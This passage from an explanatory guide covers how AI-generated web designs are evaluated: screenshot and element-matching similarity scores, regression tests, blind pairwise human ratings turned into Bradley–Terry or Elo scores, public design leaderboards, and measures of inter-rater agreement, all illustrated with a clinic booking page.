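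*Figma2Code* instead uses DINOv2, a model that learned from images without captions, because CLIP is less sensitive to details of layout. But *Code2World* (2026), which predicts what a screen will look like after a user's action, argues that DINO also captures mainly the overall meaning and can't check whether elements line up. *Visual-ERM*, which presents a model for grading rendered code, likewise found that similarity scores can be near perfect for visibly wrong output. These measures can separate rough drafts from close copies, but they are unreliable for choosing between two close copies.

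### Matching the elements

A grader can also pair up the elements of the two pages and compare each pair. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used version of this method, along with a benchmark of 484 real web pages that models had to rebuild from screenshots. A program detects the text blocks in both images and pairs them so that their wording matches as closely as possible overall. It then calculates four scores, which the table applies to the clinic. The block-match example assumes that the text blocks in the designer's picture cover 200,000 pixels, including 4,800 for the button.

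| Score | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block match | Area of the matched blocks divided by the area of all blocks, counting both pages | With the button missing, 390,400 / 395,200 = 0.99 |
| Text | Twice the number of shared characters divided by the total in both blocks | "Book" instead of "Book now" gets 8 / 12 = 0.67 |
| Position | 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the centres, whichever is larger, as a fraction of the page | An 8-pixel shift down gets 0.99, and a move of half a page gets 0.5 |
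| Colour | Closeness of the text colours, using a formula based on human colour vision | Black text gets full marks even if its background has changed from white to yellow |

The harmless shift now barely lowers the score. The missing button barely lowers it either, but the program lists the button among the unmatched blocks. A grader can use that list to fail a page for any missing element that the brief requires, whatever its size. However, the method misses icons, photographs and other elements without text. Si and colleagues designed it to complement a CLIP score, which compares the pages as a whole but misses details such as the wording.

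Separate scores also make faults easier to diagnose. *DOne* (2026) compares its system for turning designs into code with an earlier method, DCGen. DCGen put generic placeholders in suitable places and got a competitive block match score of 0.32, but its colour match score was below 0.07, compared with 0.46 for DOne.

Si and colleagues checked their scores against people's choices. For 100 of the reference pages, five annotators compared each pair of generated pages and chose the one more similar to the original. The researchers used half of the examples to fit a formula that predicted the majority's choice from the differences in the scores. The formula was right for 79.9% of the other half. Position and block match had the largest weights, at 0.76 and 0.74, followed by CLIP at 0.49 and colour at 0.35.

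Text had a weight of −0.35, but this applies only when the other scores are equal, so it doesn't mean that people like wrong words. The researchers think people look at layout and colour and pay less attention to wording. That is a reason not to tune a grader purely to people's choices, because a wrong digit in the phone number on the clinic's page would do more harm than a heading in the wrong place.

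Lai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *WebRenderBench*, skip the text detection and take the position, size and style of every visible element from the browser. They pair elements whose text is at least about 80% alike, and use position and size for elements without text. Each pair gets a position score:

(1 − |difference in left edge| / half the window width) × (1 − |difference in top edge| / half the window height)

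An 8-pixel shift down in the clinic's window scores 1 − 8/400 = 0.98. But the score is 0 if the two elements lie on opposite sides of the page's centre line. A button 40 pixels high that moves down 42 pixels would normally score about 0.9, but it scores 0 if the move takes it from just above the line to just below.

Two further scores cover alignment and style. The alignment score checks whether the same number of elements line up on both pages, so a calendar row with four days instead of five gets 0. The style score compares properties such as colours, font size and corner rounding. Repeated elements share their weight, so thirty similar day cells in a calendar together count as much as one unique element.

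These scores reveal differences that barely change the CLIP score. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average position score was 17.2% on the simplest pages and 1.6% on the most complex, while its CLIP score was 74.8 on the simpler pages as a group and 72.9 on the most complex. The measures can also rank models differently. Lai and colleagues trained a much smaller model with their own scores as the reward, and it reached a position score of 33.1% on the simplest pages. Its CLIP score on the simpler pages was 72.4, below that of the larger model. This doesn't prove that the smaller model's pages were better, because a model should do well on the measure it was trained on.

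The method needs the reference page's code as well as a picture of it. The clinic has only the picture, so it would have to use the *Design2Code* scores for the agent's first version.

### Regression testing and new work

Developers designed screenshot diffs for regression testing, which checks whether a change to a program has broken something that used to work. The reference image shows the last approved version of the same page. On the first run, Vitest saves a screenshot, fails the test and prompts the developer to review the image. Later runs compare the page with that image, which the developer replaces only after an intended change. Any other difference is unintended and therefore suspicious, so strict limits on how much the images may differ make sense.

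When an agent builds a new page, no approved version exists. The clinic's reference image shows one page the designer would accept, but there may be many others. A difference from the image could be a mistake, a reasonable alternative or an improvement, and graders can't distinguish these by setting a stricter limit on how much the screenshot may differ.

Using several references can help. In web-platform-tests, the browser makers' test suite, a test can list more than one reference page and passes if it matches any of them. The clinic's designer could likewise approve three layouts, and the grader could compare the screenshot with whichever is closest. But this covers only the alternatives the designer has thought of.

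The reference may not be the best design. Si and colleagues showed annotators original web pages next to copies by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, without revealing which was which. The annotators judged the copy better designed in 64% of cases, but similar enough to replace the original in only 49%. The 64% may be too high, because the researchers had replaced the original pages' photographs and videos with placeholders. Even so, wherever a copy was better because it differed from the original, the improvement would have lowered its similarity score.

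The same would happen if the agent moved the submit button up from under the cancellation policy. Moving it by half the page's height would cut its position score in *Design2Code* to 0.5. The clinic should therefore use similarity only for criterion 10 and reward the better position under the other criteria. It can also ask the designer which parts of the picture the page must match. The grader might compare the logo, the header and the main colours strictly but accept any order for the form.

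Once the clinic has approved a page, a screenshot of it can become the reference for later revisions. If the receptionist then asks for darker lettering on the button, a regression test will show whether the edit also moved the calendar. The test needs separate images of the empty form, the form with a day selected, the error message for a bad phone number and the confirmation, each at desktop and phone size. Faults that appear only in motion, such as a menu that flickers as it opens, need a recording instead.

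## Collecting human ratings

The clinic has to ask people whether the booking page looks calm or trustworthy, because comparing it with the designer's picture can't show this. Suppose four agents have each built a page that passes every gate, and the clinic wants to choose one.

### Choosing the raters

Patients are the natural raters because they will use the page. They know whether they understand the treatment names and would trust the page with a phone number. The clinic should recruit patients of different ages, including some who rarely book anything online. But many patients will struggle to say why a page feels untidy.

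Designers can usually explain it in terms specific enough for an agent to act on. But their taste can differ from the patients', and a professional panel may contain fewer designers than it seems. In the panel Jung and colleagues recruited for *UI-Bench*, 65.5% were designers, and the others had roles such as web developer or researcher. Only 10.8% of the panel had ever used an AI tool to build a website or app, which probably made them less likely to recognise a tool by its style.

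An open crowd, made up of whoever visits a voting website, is cheap, grows quickly, and brings requests that no researcher would have thought of. But the visitors select themselves, so the crowd can be narrow. In *Launch HN* (2025), the founders of Design Arena, a site where people vote on AI-made designs, described their users as mostly developers and designers. Research panels can be narrow too. The 15 raters for *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) all had graduate degrees in computer science and worked on image aesthetics, and 12 were men.

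For the clinic, patients should judge criteria 5 to 9, and the designer should judge how closely the page follows the picture. If designers also rate calmness and disagree with the patients, the clinic should report both results, because an average would not represent either group's ratings.

### Running the comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two artifacts and judges which is better. Four pages make six pairs, so twenty patients who each judge all six pairs give 120 votes. The clinic can collect them like this:

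1. Remove the agents' names and logos, and copy the pages to neutral web addresses.
2. For each patient, shuffle the order of the six pairs and which page of each pair comes first.
3. Ask the patient to make a booking on both pages, using a phone.
4. Ask, "Which page would you rather use to book an appointment?" and offer four answers: the first, the second, both equally good, both equally bad.
5. Ask for the reason in a sentence.
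6. Keep each patient's votes hidden from the others.

Hiding the votes prevents herding. Jung and colleagues cite research in which a single early up-vote raised a post's final score by about 25%.

People can favour a position, and shuffling spreads that advantage evenly across the agents. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (May 2026) that voters in one new type of comparison favoured the model on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model to keep these advantages out of the ratings.

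Raters need to use the pages as well as look at them. Jung and colleagues made raters view each whole page in full screen before voting. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WebViSE*, had raters scroll, hover and click through both websites, and told them not to prefer a site merely because it had more animation.

The wording of the question determines what the votes measure. Jung and colleagues asked about delivery to a client because they worried that "Which one do you like more?" would bring out personal taste instead of professional standards. For *AesCode* (2026), a system that trains models to write visually appealing code, raters chose the more "aesthetically polished" of two outputs without seeing the task, so a good-looking page that ignored its brief could have won. The clinic wants patients to book, so it asks raters about booking, and it can ask separately which page looks calmer.

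Researchers disagree about whether to allow ties, and Jung and colleagues didn't. A forced choice gets an answer from every rater, but an even split could mean either that nobody saw a difference or that half the raters strongly preferred each page. In *EZCAM* (2026), a paper on automatic photography, 37 people compared 60 pairs of pictures and could also answer "similar" or "cannot judge". They often chose "similar" when the two pictures had close automatic aesthetic scores. When the gap was larger, raters preferred the higher-scoring picture in 79% of cases, rising to between 93% and 97% for the widest gaps.

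It also helps to separate ties between good outputs from ties between bad ones. When Arena analysed the early votes on WebDev Arena, its ranking for web apps, 26% were ties, and in 18% of all votes the voter rated both apps bad. This was often because the code would not compile or called for a library that didn't exist. Voters can't judge a model's taste from an app that never starts, so the clinic holds a vote only on pages that pass its gates.

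A rater's reason, such as "I couldn't find the button", shows the agent what to change, which a lost vote doesn't. People can be wrong about why they prefer something, so the clinic should treat a reason as a possible explanation and check it by watching patients use the page.

Tired raters get careless, and volunteers leave. Jung and colleagues split the work into sessions of 30 votes and recommended a day's break between sessions. They asked each expert for 60 votes and got an average of 21.

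### Scores or comparisons

The clinic could instead ask patients to score each page from 0 to 5. Each patient would then make four judgements instead of six, or 20 instead of 190 if there were twenty pages. But people use scales differently. One patient gives a good page a 3 and another gives it a 5, and the same patient may become stricter after seeing a better page.

*Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* (Feng, Li et al., 2026) tested whether scores reflect what people prefer. Eight experts scored images and also compared them directly. The rankings implied by each expert's scores matched that same expert's direct comparisons poorly, so differences in taste between people can't explain the mismatch. The experts also agreed substantially more often about the best and worst images when they ranked them directly.

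The researchers then built a benchmark from comparisons alone. It has 400 tasks with 1,195 images, about three per task, from fine art, photography and illustration. The images in a task share a subject, so a rater can't choose one just because they prefer mountains to portraits. Ten experts judged each task independently, and their consensus became the answer. ACTION, a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says the whole collection contains more than 13,000 expert judgements.

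Twenty leading AI models and six specialised image-scoring models took the test. A model passed a task only if it correctly picked both the best and the worst image in all three random orderings of the images. Feng and colleagues reported that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 26.5% of the tasks. Human experts scored 68.9%.

The 26.5% pass rate is above the 17% that a model would get by choosing the best and worst of three images at random and keeping that choice in every order. But a model that was right 64% of the time in any single order would also pass about 26% of the tasks if its mistakes were independent, because 0.64³ ≈ 0.26. Some of the failures may therefore come from inconsistency instead of poor taste. The finding about scores is more useful to the clinic than the ranking of models, because newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 and paintings differ from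 booking pages.

Feng and colleagues found that training on 2,000 expert comparisons brought the accuracy of a model with 35 billion parameters close to that of an open model with 397 billion.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the two methods in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and used Kendall's *W* to measure agreement, where 0 means the rankings have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gain tended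 to be largest for the most subjective qualities.

The comparisons took far more work, with 45,900 judgements against 3,750 scores. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with equal numbers of judgements, and comparisons still did better. They had also halved the number of comparisons by using 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs for each type of painting. In a simulation, the ranking from half the pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all pairs.

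But comparisons show only which artifact is better, so a bad page can win if the other is worse. On *AUV-Bench*, some models won almost 80% of their comparisons, although the leading models' designs scored only 2.78 to 3.18 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by combining comparisons with scores. They ranked paintings by comparison and tied the ranking to the 1–5 scale, using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as anchors. The clinic can use a simpler method, choosing the page by comparison and then having patients score the winner to see whether it is good enough to publish.

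### Turning votes into ratings

With four pages and twenty patients, the clinic can just count wins. Counting is unfair when some competitors meet stronger opponents than others, as happens on a voting site with dozens of models. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, handles this by giving each competitor *i* a strength *s*ᵢ such that

P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

In an invented example with three agents, A beats B in 30 of 40 votes, and B beats C in 20 of 30. Raters never compare A with C. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, since 6 / (6 + 2) = 75% and 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%. The model predicts that A would beat C in 6 / (6 + 1) = 86% of votes.

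Real results rarely fit exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. It starts with all strengths at 1 and updates each one repeatedly:

new *s*ᵢ = (wins of *i*) / Σⱼ [*n*ᵢⱼ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)]

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of votes between *i* and *j*. In the example, the first round gives A 30 / (40/2) = 1.5, B 30 / (40/2 + 30/2) = 0.86 and C 10 / (30/2) = 0.67. Further rounds bring the ratios to 6 : 2 : 1. Design Arena's *Methodology* describes this type of procedure, which stops when the strengths settle to within 0.0001 or after 200 rounds.

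Strengths can differ by factors of hundreds, so most rankings show them on a logarithmic scale, *R* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*), often with a constant added to every rating. The prediction becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, equal ratings predict that each side wins 50% of contests, and a 400-point lead predicts ten wins for every loss. In November 2026, Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) rated designs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1713 and designs by human professionals at 1739. The 26-point gap predicts 10^(26/400) ≈ 1.16 human wins for every model win, so the model should win 1 / 2.16, or about 46%, of its direct contests with the human designs.

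Elo's original method updates ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. If *K* is 32 and Claude Fable 5.2 wins a vote against a human design, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.46), or about 17 points. Updating ratings after each game suits chess players, whose skill changes over the years. A given version of a model stays the same, so Arena fits all the votes together with Bradley–Terry, and the order of the votes doesn't matter.

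Ties need a rule. One option is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena did when it calculated win rates for types of web app. Another is Davidson's extension of the model, which Zhao and colleagues used as a check on their Elo ratings:

P(tie) = *ν*√(*s*_A*s*_B) / (*s*_A + *s*_B + *ν*√(*s*_A*s*_B))

The constant *ν* reflects how readily raters declare ties. If *ν* is 0.5, two equal competitors tie in 20% of votes, and two whose strengths are 9 and 1 tie in 13%. The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995.

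All these models give each competitor a single strength, but people's preferences don't always fit a single ranking. Suppose most patients prefer page A to B for its colours, B to C for its calendar, and C to A for its large text. No set of strengths can reproduce that cycle, so the model will rate the three pages about equally. A single ranking also can't show that older patients prefer one page and younger patients another, unless the clinic fits the model to each group separately.

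### Four public rankings

Four rankings of AI-made designs use blind pairwise votes:

| Ranking | Voters | Tasks | Rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena | Any visitor | Visitors' own requests | Bradley–Terry |
| Design Arena | Any visitor | Visitors' own requests | Bradley–Terry |
| UI-Bench | 194 invited professionals | 30 briefs written by GPT-5 | TrueSkill |
| Frontier Design Benchmark | 68 professional designers | 33 real client briefs | Elo |

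On WebDev Arena, which started in December 2024, two models each build the app a visitor asks for, and the visitor tries both before voting. Voters also see apps with errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so the rating reflects both design and the ability to write working code. Many early visitors just clicked a sample request on the home page. Arena later removed the duplicates, which cut the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but hardly changed the ranking.

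WebDev Arena is now part of Arena's coding rankings. On 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed 90 models and 391,241 votes, with Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 1654. That standing is out of date because Arena recalculated the model's score in July and has added many newer models. A more recent ranking, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), had Claude Fable 5.2 first on 22 November, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But the index covers coding in general and uses events from agents' sessions, such as retries and complaints, as well as votes, so a high place in it is weak evidence of good visual design.

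Design Arena gives each request to four models and arranges five contests. Two pairs compete, then the winners meet, then the losers, and the fifth contest settles the rest of the order. One visitor can cast all five votes on a request. Those votes aren't independent, because a visitor who dislikes dark backgrounds may vote against them several times. Anyone calculating the uncertainty of a rating should therefore treat each visitor's session, rather than each vote, as the unit. Design Arena weights all votes equally and filters none out, but it leaves models with fewer than 50 comparisons off its main charts.

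Jung and colleagues tested ten tools for UI-Bench in August 2025 and rated them with TrueSkill, which is similar to Elo and gives each tool an estimated skill and an uncertainty. Every tool started each brief at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.33, and its final rating is its average over the 30 briefs. Orchids came first with 30.12 and won 67.5% of its votes, ahead of Figma Make with 27.46. The 95% interval for Orchids runs from 26.6 to 33.6 and overlaps those of every tool except v0 and Replit, although Jung and colleagues see a clear separation between the leaders and the rest. Figma Make worked from shorter briefs because it accepted only 500 characters. The study included no human designs, so it can't measure how far the tools' designs were from professional work.

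The Frontier Design Benchmark does include them. Contra Labs took the briefs from real clients, and for each brief a professional design competes with the models' designs. By November 2026 it had 4,311 votes. Part of its ranking looks like this:

| Place | Designer | Rating | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gestalt (an unreleased system) | 1931 | 90% |
| 2 | Human professionals | 1739 | 74% |
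| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 73% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1691 | 73% |
| 5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1668 | 70% |
| 7 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1663 | 71% |
| 12 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1366 | 36% |
| 17 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1121 | 12% |

The share of votes won is an average over all opponents, so Claude Fable 5.2 can win 73% overall and still be the slight underdog against the human designs. Similarly, GPT-6.1 Sol can rank above Kimi K3.1 Pro while winning slightly less often, since its opponents may have been stronger. The 95% intervals for the win rates of the human designs (71% to 78%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (69% to 76%) overlap so much that second and third place could easily swap. Gestalt's 192-point lead over the human designs is much more certain, and at that margin Gestalt should win about three in four direct contests. How well the votes match the designs' rubric scores is a separate question.

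Ratings from different sites are not comparable. A rating depends on the other competitors and on an arbitrary constant, so 1713 on one site and 1654 on another don't show which model designs better.

Companies with a stake in the results run all four. Arena sells model developers evaluations based on its votes, according to *Design Arena From Ranking to Diagnostics* by the investment research firm Sacra. Design Arena belongs to a start-up, Arcada Labs, according to Y Combinator's *Design Arena*, and Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* warns that the labs the site ranks are also its customers. UI-Bench comes from AfterQuery, which supplies data to AI developers and says on its website that its annualized revenue has passed $100 million. Contra runs a marketplace for freelance creatives and promotes them as judges of AI work, so it benefits if clients value professional designers.

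None of this shows that a ranking is wrong. Blind voting makes it hard to favour a customer in individual votes, but the company running the ranking still decides which models to include, which votes to count and when to publish. Outsiders can check those decisions only if the company releases its votes and rules.

### How many judgements each pair needs

Sun and colleagues used human votes to test WebViSE, which gives a model design techniques taken from existing websites. Each of seven models built 50 pairs of websites, with one site in each pair made using WebViSE and the other without it. Four people divided up the 350 pairs, and one person judged each pair, choosing either site or "No Preference". The WebViSE sites got more votes for all seven models, by margins of 12 to 34 percentage points.

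The study was blind and the raters used the sites, but no two raters judged the same pair, so their agreement can't be calculated. WebViSE often adds effects such as transitions that respond to scrolling. If one of the four raters loved movement, nobody could tell from the data whether that person's votes reflected taste or quality.

The smallest margin could also be due to chance. Suppose a 12-point margin on 50 pairs came from 20 votes for WebViSE, 14 against and 16 without a preference (an invented split that matches the margin). The 95% interval would then run from about −11 to +35 points, so that model's result alone would be weak evidence. WebViSE's wins on all seven models are more convincing, because if it made no difference and each model's result were a coin toss, it would win all seven only once in 128 times.

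One judgement per pair can be enough for measuring average preference. With money for 350 votes, judging 350 different pairs once gives a more precise average than judging 70 pairs five times, because it covers more websites. The voting sites take much the same approach. But a set of correct answers for testing a model judge needs several verdicts per pair, so that the answer doesn't depend on one person's taste. A compromise is to have every rater judge some of the same pairs. If all four raters had judged the same 50 pairs and divided the other 300 among themselves, the study would have needed 500 votes instead of 350.

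For AesCode, five people judged each of 168 pairs. *AesRM* (2026), which grades how videos look, used six experts from art academies and needed fewer judgements per pair. Two experts judged each pair, and a third joined only if they disagreed, since a third can't change the majority when the first two agree. At a hypothetical agreement rate of 80%, this scheme would need an average of 2.2 judgements per pair instead of 3.

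Some researchers discard pairs on which raters disagree. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes keeping only pairs with at least three raters and 60% agreement. If agreement means the share of raters in the majority, and raters must choose one of two artifacts, this rule removes no pairs with exactly three or five raters, because the majority is always at least 67% of three raters and at least 60% of five. A stricter rule would remove more doubtful pairs but make the remaining test easier than the choices people really face.

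### Slides, documents, video and 3D work

The same methods work for other artifacts, though judging them can take much longer. The AesCode raters chose the more polished slide in each pair, which takes seconds. Deciding whether a slide deck makes the right argument for its audience requires someone who knows the job.

For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, contributed 1,320 tasks from their work. The deliverables include documents, slides, spreadsheets and some audio and video. For each of the 220 tasks in the public portion, experts in the same occupation saw the request along with unlabelled work by a professional and by AI models. They judged whether the model's work was better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, and gave reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

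Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. That figure includes ties, so it isn't quite near parity. A model that was as good as the professional and tied in a tenth of cases would score 55%. The raters' reasons showed that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for looks, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, a difference that a single preference vote would have hidden.

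The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers larger freelance projects, including 3D product models, animated videos, architectural plans and games. Each of its 240 projects has a brief, input files and the work of a paid professional. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

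A success rate that low hardly distinguishes one agent from another, so the researchers also had evaluators compare agents' work directly and calculated Elo ratings, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. An agent's rating can improve long before a client would accept its work.

Both sets of results date from autumn 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between 47.6% and 2.5% reflects differences in the agents and the standards for success as well as in the difficulty of the tasks. The evaluator's equipment also matters for video and 3D work. Stills don't show faults in motion, on web pages or in video, and a single view of a 3D chair may hide a missing back leg.

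## Measuring how far raters agree

If the clinic had asked a different twenty patients, another page might have won. How much such results vary depends partly on inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent raters give the same verdict on the same artifacts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of artifacts on which two raters match. But two raters who chose between two pages by tossing coins would match about half the time, so 60% agreement on a two-way choice is only 10 percentage points above chance.

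### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose the clinic's receptionist and one of its dentists each choose the better page in the same 100 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Dentist chooses A | Dentist chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Receptionist chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

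The calculation has three steps:

1. The two agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.75.
2. The receptionist chooses A 60% of the time and the dentist 55%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51.
3. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.24 / 0.49 = 0.49.

The two raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative kappa means less.

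Kappa can be close to zero even when raw agreement is high. Suppose the same two people check 100 pages and mark each as pass or fail. Both pass 90 pages, the receptionist alone fails five, and the dentist alone fails five others. They agree on 90% of the pages. But each passes 95%, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

This reflects a real problem, because the clinic wants to know which pages to send back and the two people failed entirely different pages. The clinic can show this by reporting agreement on each verdict separately. Of the 190 pass verdicts, 180 (95%) match the other person's, but none of the ten fail verdicts do.

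### Choosing a measure

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who sort artifacts into categories. Other data need other measures:

| Data | Measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, categories such as pass and fail | Cohen's kappa |
| Any number of raters, categories or ordered scales, possibly with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores, especially if the grader will average them | Intraclass correlation |
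| Complete rankings | Kendall's *W* |

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the example with 100 pairs, the receptionist and the dentist disagreed on 25%. Together they made 200 choices, 115 for A and 85 for B. Two choices drawn at random from those 200 would differ 49.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 0.491 = 0.49, the same as kappa.

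Alpha can also treat scores that are close together as a smaller disagreement than scores that are far apart. One version squares the difference between two scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 0 against a 5 counts as 25. The ordinal version suits scales whose steps may be uneven. It bases the size of the disagreement on how many of the collected ratings lie between the two scores.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the pages:

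ICC = variance between pages / (variance between pages + variance from disagreement)

*Biomedical Concept Relatedness* (2020), a study in which annotators scored how closely medical concepts are related, cites a list of ten types of ICC. They differ, for example, in how they treat a constant gap between raters. If the dentist scores every page exactly one point below the receptionist, an ICC for consistency is 1, but an ICC for absolute agreement is lower. The clinic needs the ICC for absolute agreement if a page must score at least 3 to go online, because the dentist would reject some pages that the receptionist would accept.

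### Averaging several raters

An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of several raters' average, and the average is more reliable. Suppose differences between pages account for 0.37 of the variance in one rater's scores, and disagreement accounts for the other 0.63. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging three raters' scores reduces the variance from disagreement to 0.63 / 3 = 0.21 and leaves the variance between pages at 0.37. Reliability rises from 0.37 to 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.21) = 0.64.

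The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of raters. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With seven raters, this is 2.59 / 3.22 = 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes sixteen, so each further improvement costs more.

*k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues that when the data are averages, the right figure to report is the reliability of the average. But that figure depends on who the raters are. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) uses this kind of ICC for ratings of news articles and notes that the version it chose assumes a random sample of possible raters, although its own raters were hand-picked experts. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the raters share. If seven young designers all like pale grey lettering, their average score will be very reliable but a poor guide to what older patients can read.

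### How much designers agree

The figure of 0.37 is typical of the professional designers in *AUV-Bench*. The researchers recruited 51 designers with at least three years' experience and first showed them 40 example pages, one for each score from 1 to 5 on each of eight qualities. Three designers then scored each of the 1,395 pages on all eight. The researchers excluded seven designers who had given only 1s or only 5s. The table shows how far the remaining 44 agreed.

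| Quality | Alpha | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0.431 | 0.694 |
| Match between images and text | 0.402 | 0.667 |
| Consistency of components | 0.399 | 0.672 |
| Consistency of visual style | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| Graphics and imagery | 0.346 | 0.614 |
| Typography | 0.334 | 0.609 |
| Quality of the wording | 0.334 | 0.610 |
| Colour | 0.328 | 0.596 |

The designers agreed slightly more about layout than about colour, but agreement was similar across all the qualities. They agreed less about the wording, though it might seem easier to judge objectively than visual style. The last column is calculated from the reliability of single ratings with the Spearman–Brown formula, so it doesn't test whether three new designers would produce the same averages.

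Agreement was lower in a study of choices between similar screens. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 people each compared the same 600 pairs of mobile screens. The pairs came from 100 descriptions, each with four versions coded by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had to call one screen "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option to declare a tie.

Two participants chose the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. The left and right screens each won about half the votes, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.248. Alpha was also 0.248.

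Agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha to 0.104 when all four answers were kept separate, but that calculation treats "better" and "much better" as unrelated categories. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, reported an alpha of 0.265 using an ordinal version that accounts for the order of the answers. Participants also used the scale very differently. One gave the milder answers 6% of the time and another 99.5%, so one person's "much better" can't be compared directly with another's.

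Agreement also varied by type of screen, from 72% for forms down to 54% to 57% for login, camera, media player and terms-of-service screens. Peng and colleagues suggest that structured layouts with a clear main action make people more likely to agree. The clinic's booking page is mostly a form, so the clinic's patients may agree more than the overall figure suggests. Even so, if raters pick each of two options equally often, 72% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.44.

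Peng and colleagues gave conflicting descriptions of the 20 participants. In 2025, they said all 20 were designers with at least a year of professional experience. In 2026, they reported the same agreement figures, apparently from the same data, but described a group that ranged from students with one introductory course to people whose jobs involved design. If the later description is correct, inexperience may explain some of the disagreement.

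The designers in *AUV-Bench* scored pages from many different websites, which probably differed more than four versions of one screen do. Large differences are easier to agree on, so the lower alpha doesn't show that these participants were worse judges than the designers.

### Noise or taste

Researchers disagree about what low agreement means. Some treat it as noise that better instructions should reduce, because raters misread the question, get tired or draw the line in different places. *AUV-Bench* included example pages for this purpose, and written rubrics with firm rules about ties raised agreement in the study by Li and colleagues.

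In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five designers marked whether AI-made graphics contained no, minor or major "hallucinations", meaning elements that the prompt did not call for. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other. For more than half of the images, the designers were split only between "no" and "minor". Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of images as "major". They seem to have set different thresholds rather than marked images at random, so a clearer definition of "minor" could remove much of the disagreement.

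Others treat disagreement as a real difference in taste. If eight of twenty patients prefer the page that lost, better instructions won't make them like the winner, and labeling the winner as better misrepresents their preference.

To test whether people's choices were stable, Peng and colleagues invited the participants back to look at the 106 pairs on which the vote had split 10–10 or 11–9. The 13 who took part gave reasons for their earlier choices and could change them, and 92.7% of the choices stayed the same. This figure may overstate how stable the choices were, because participants could see their earlier choices and may have wanted to be consistent.

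The written reasons are better evidence. Participants differed on whether screens should be light or dark, and whether they should show a few options or everything at once, and these differences carried over from one screen to another. When the researchers split the set of screens into two halves, participants who stressed readability over polish in one half tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation for light versus dark colours was only 0.53. Both figures describe participants' explanations, not their choices.

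A majority label can therefore be wrong for many people. Peng and colleagues found that participants' choices matched the majority's 66.9% of the time when they had a mild preference and 77.7% when they had a strong one. The average, weighted by how often people gave each kind of answer, is about 70%, so roughly three in ten individual choices differ from the majority label.

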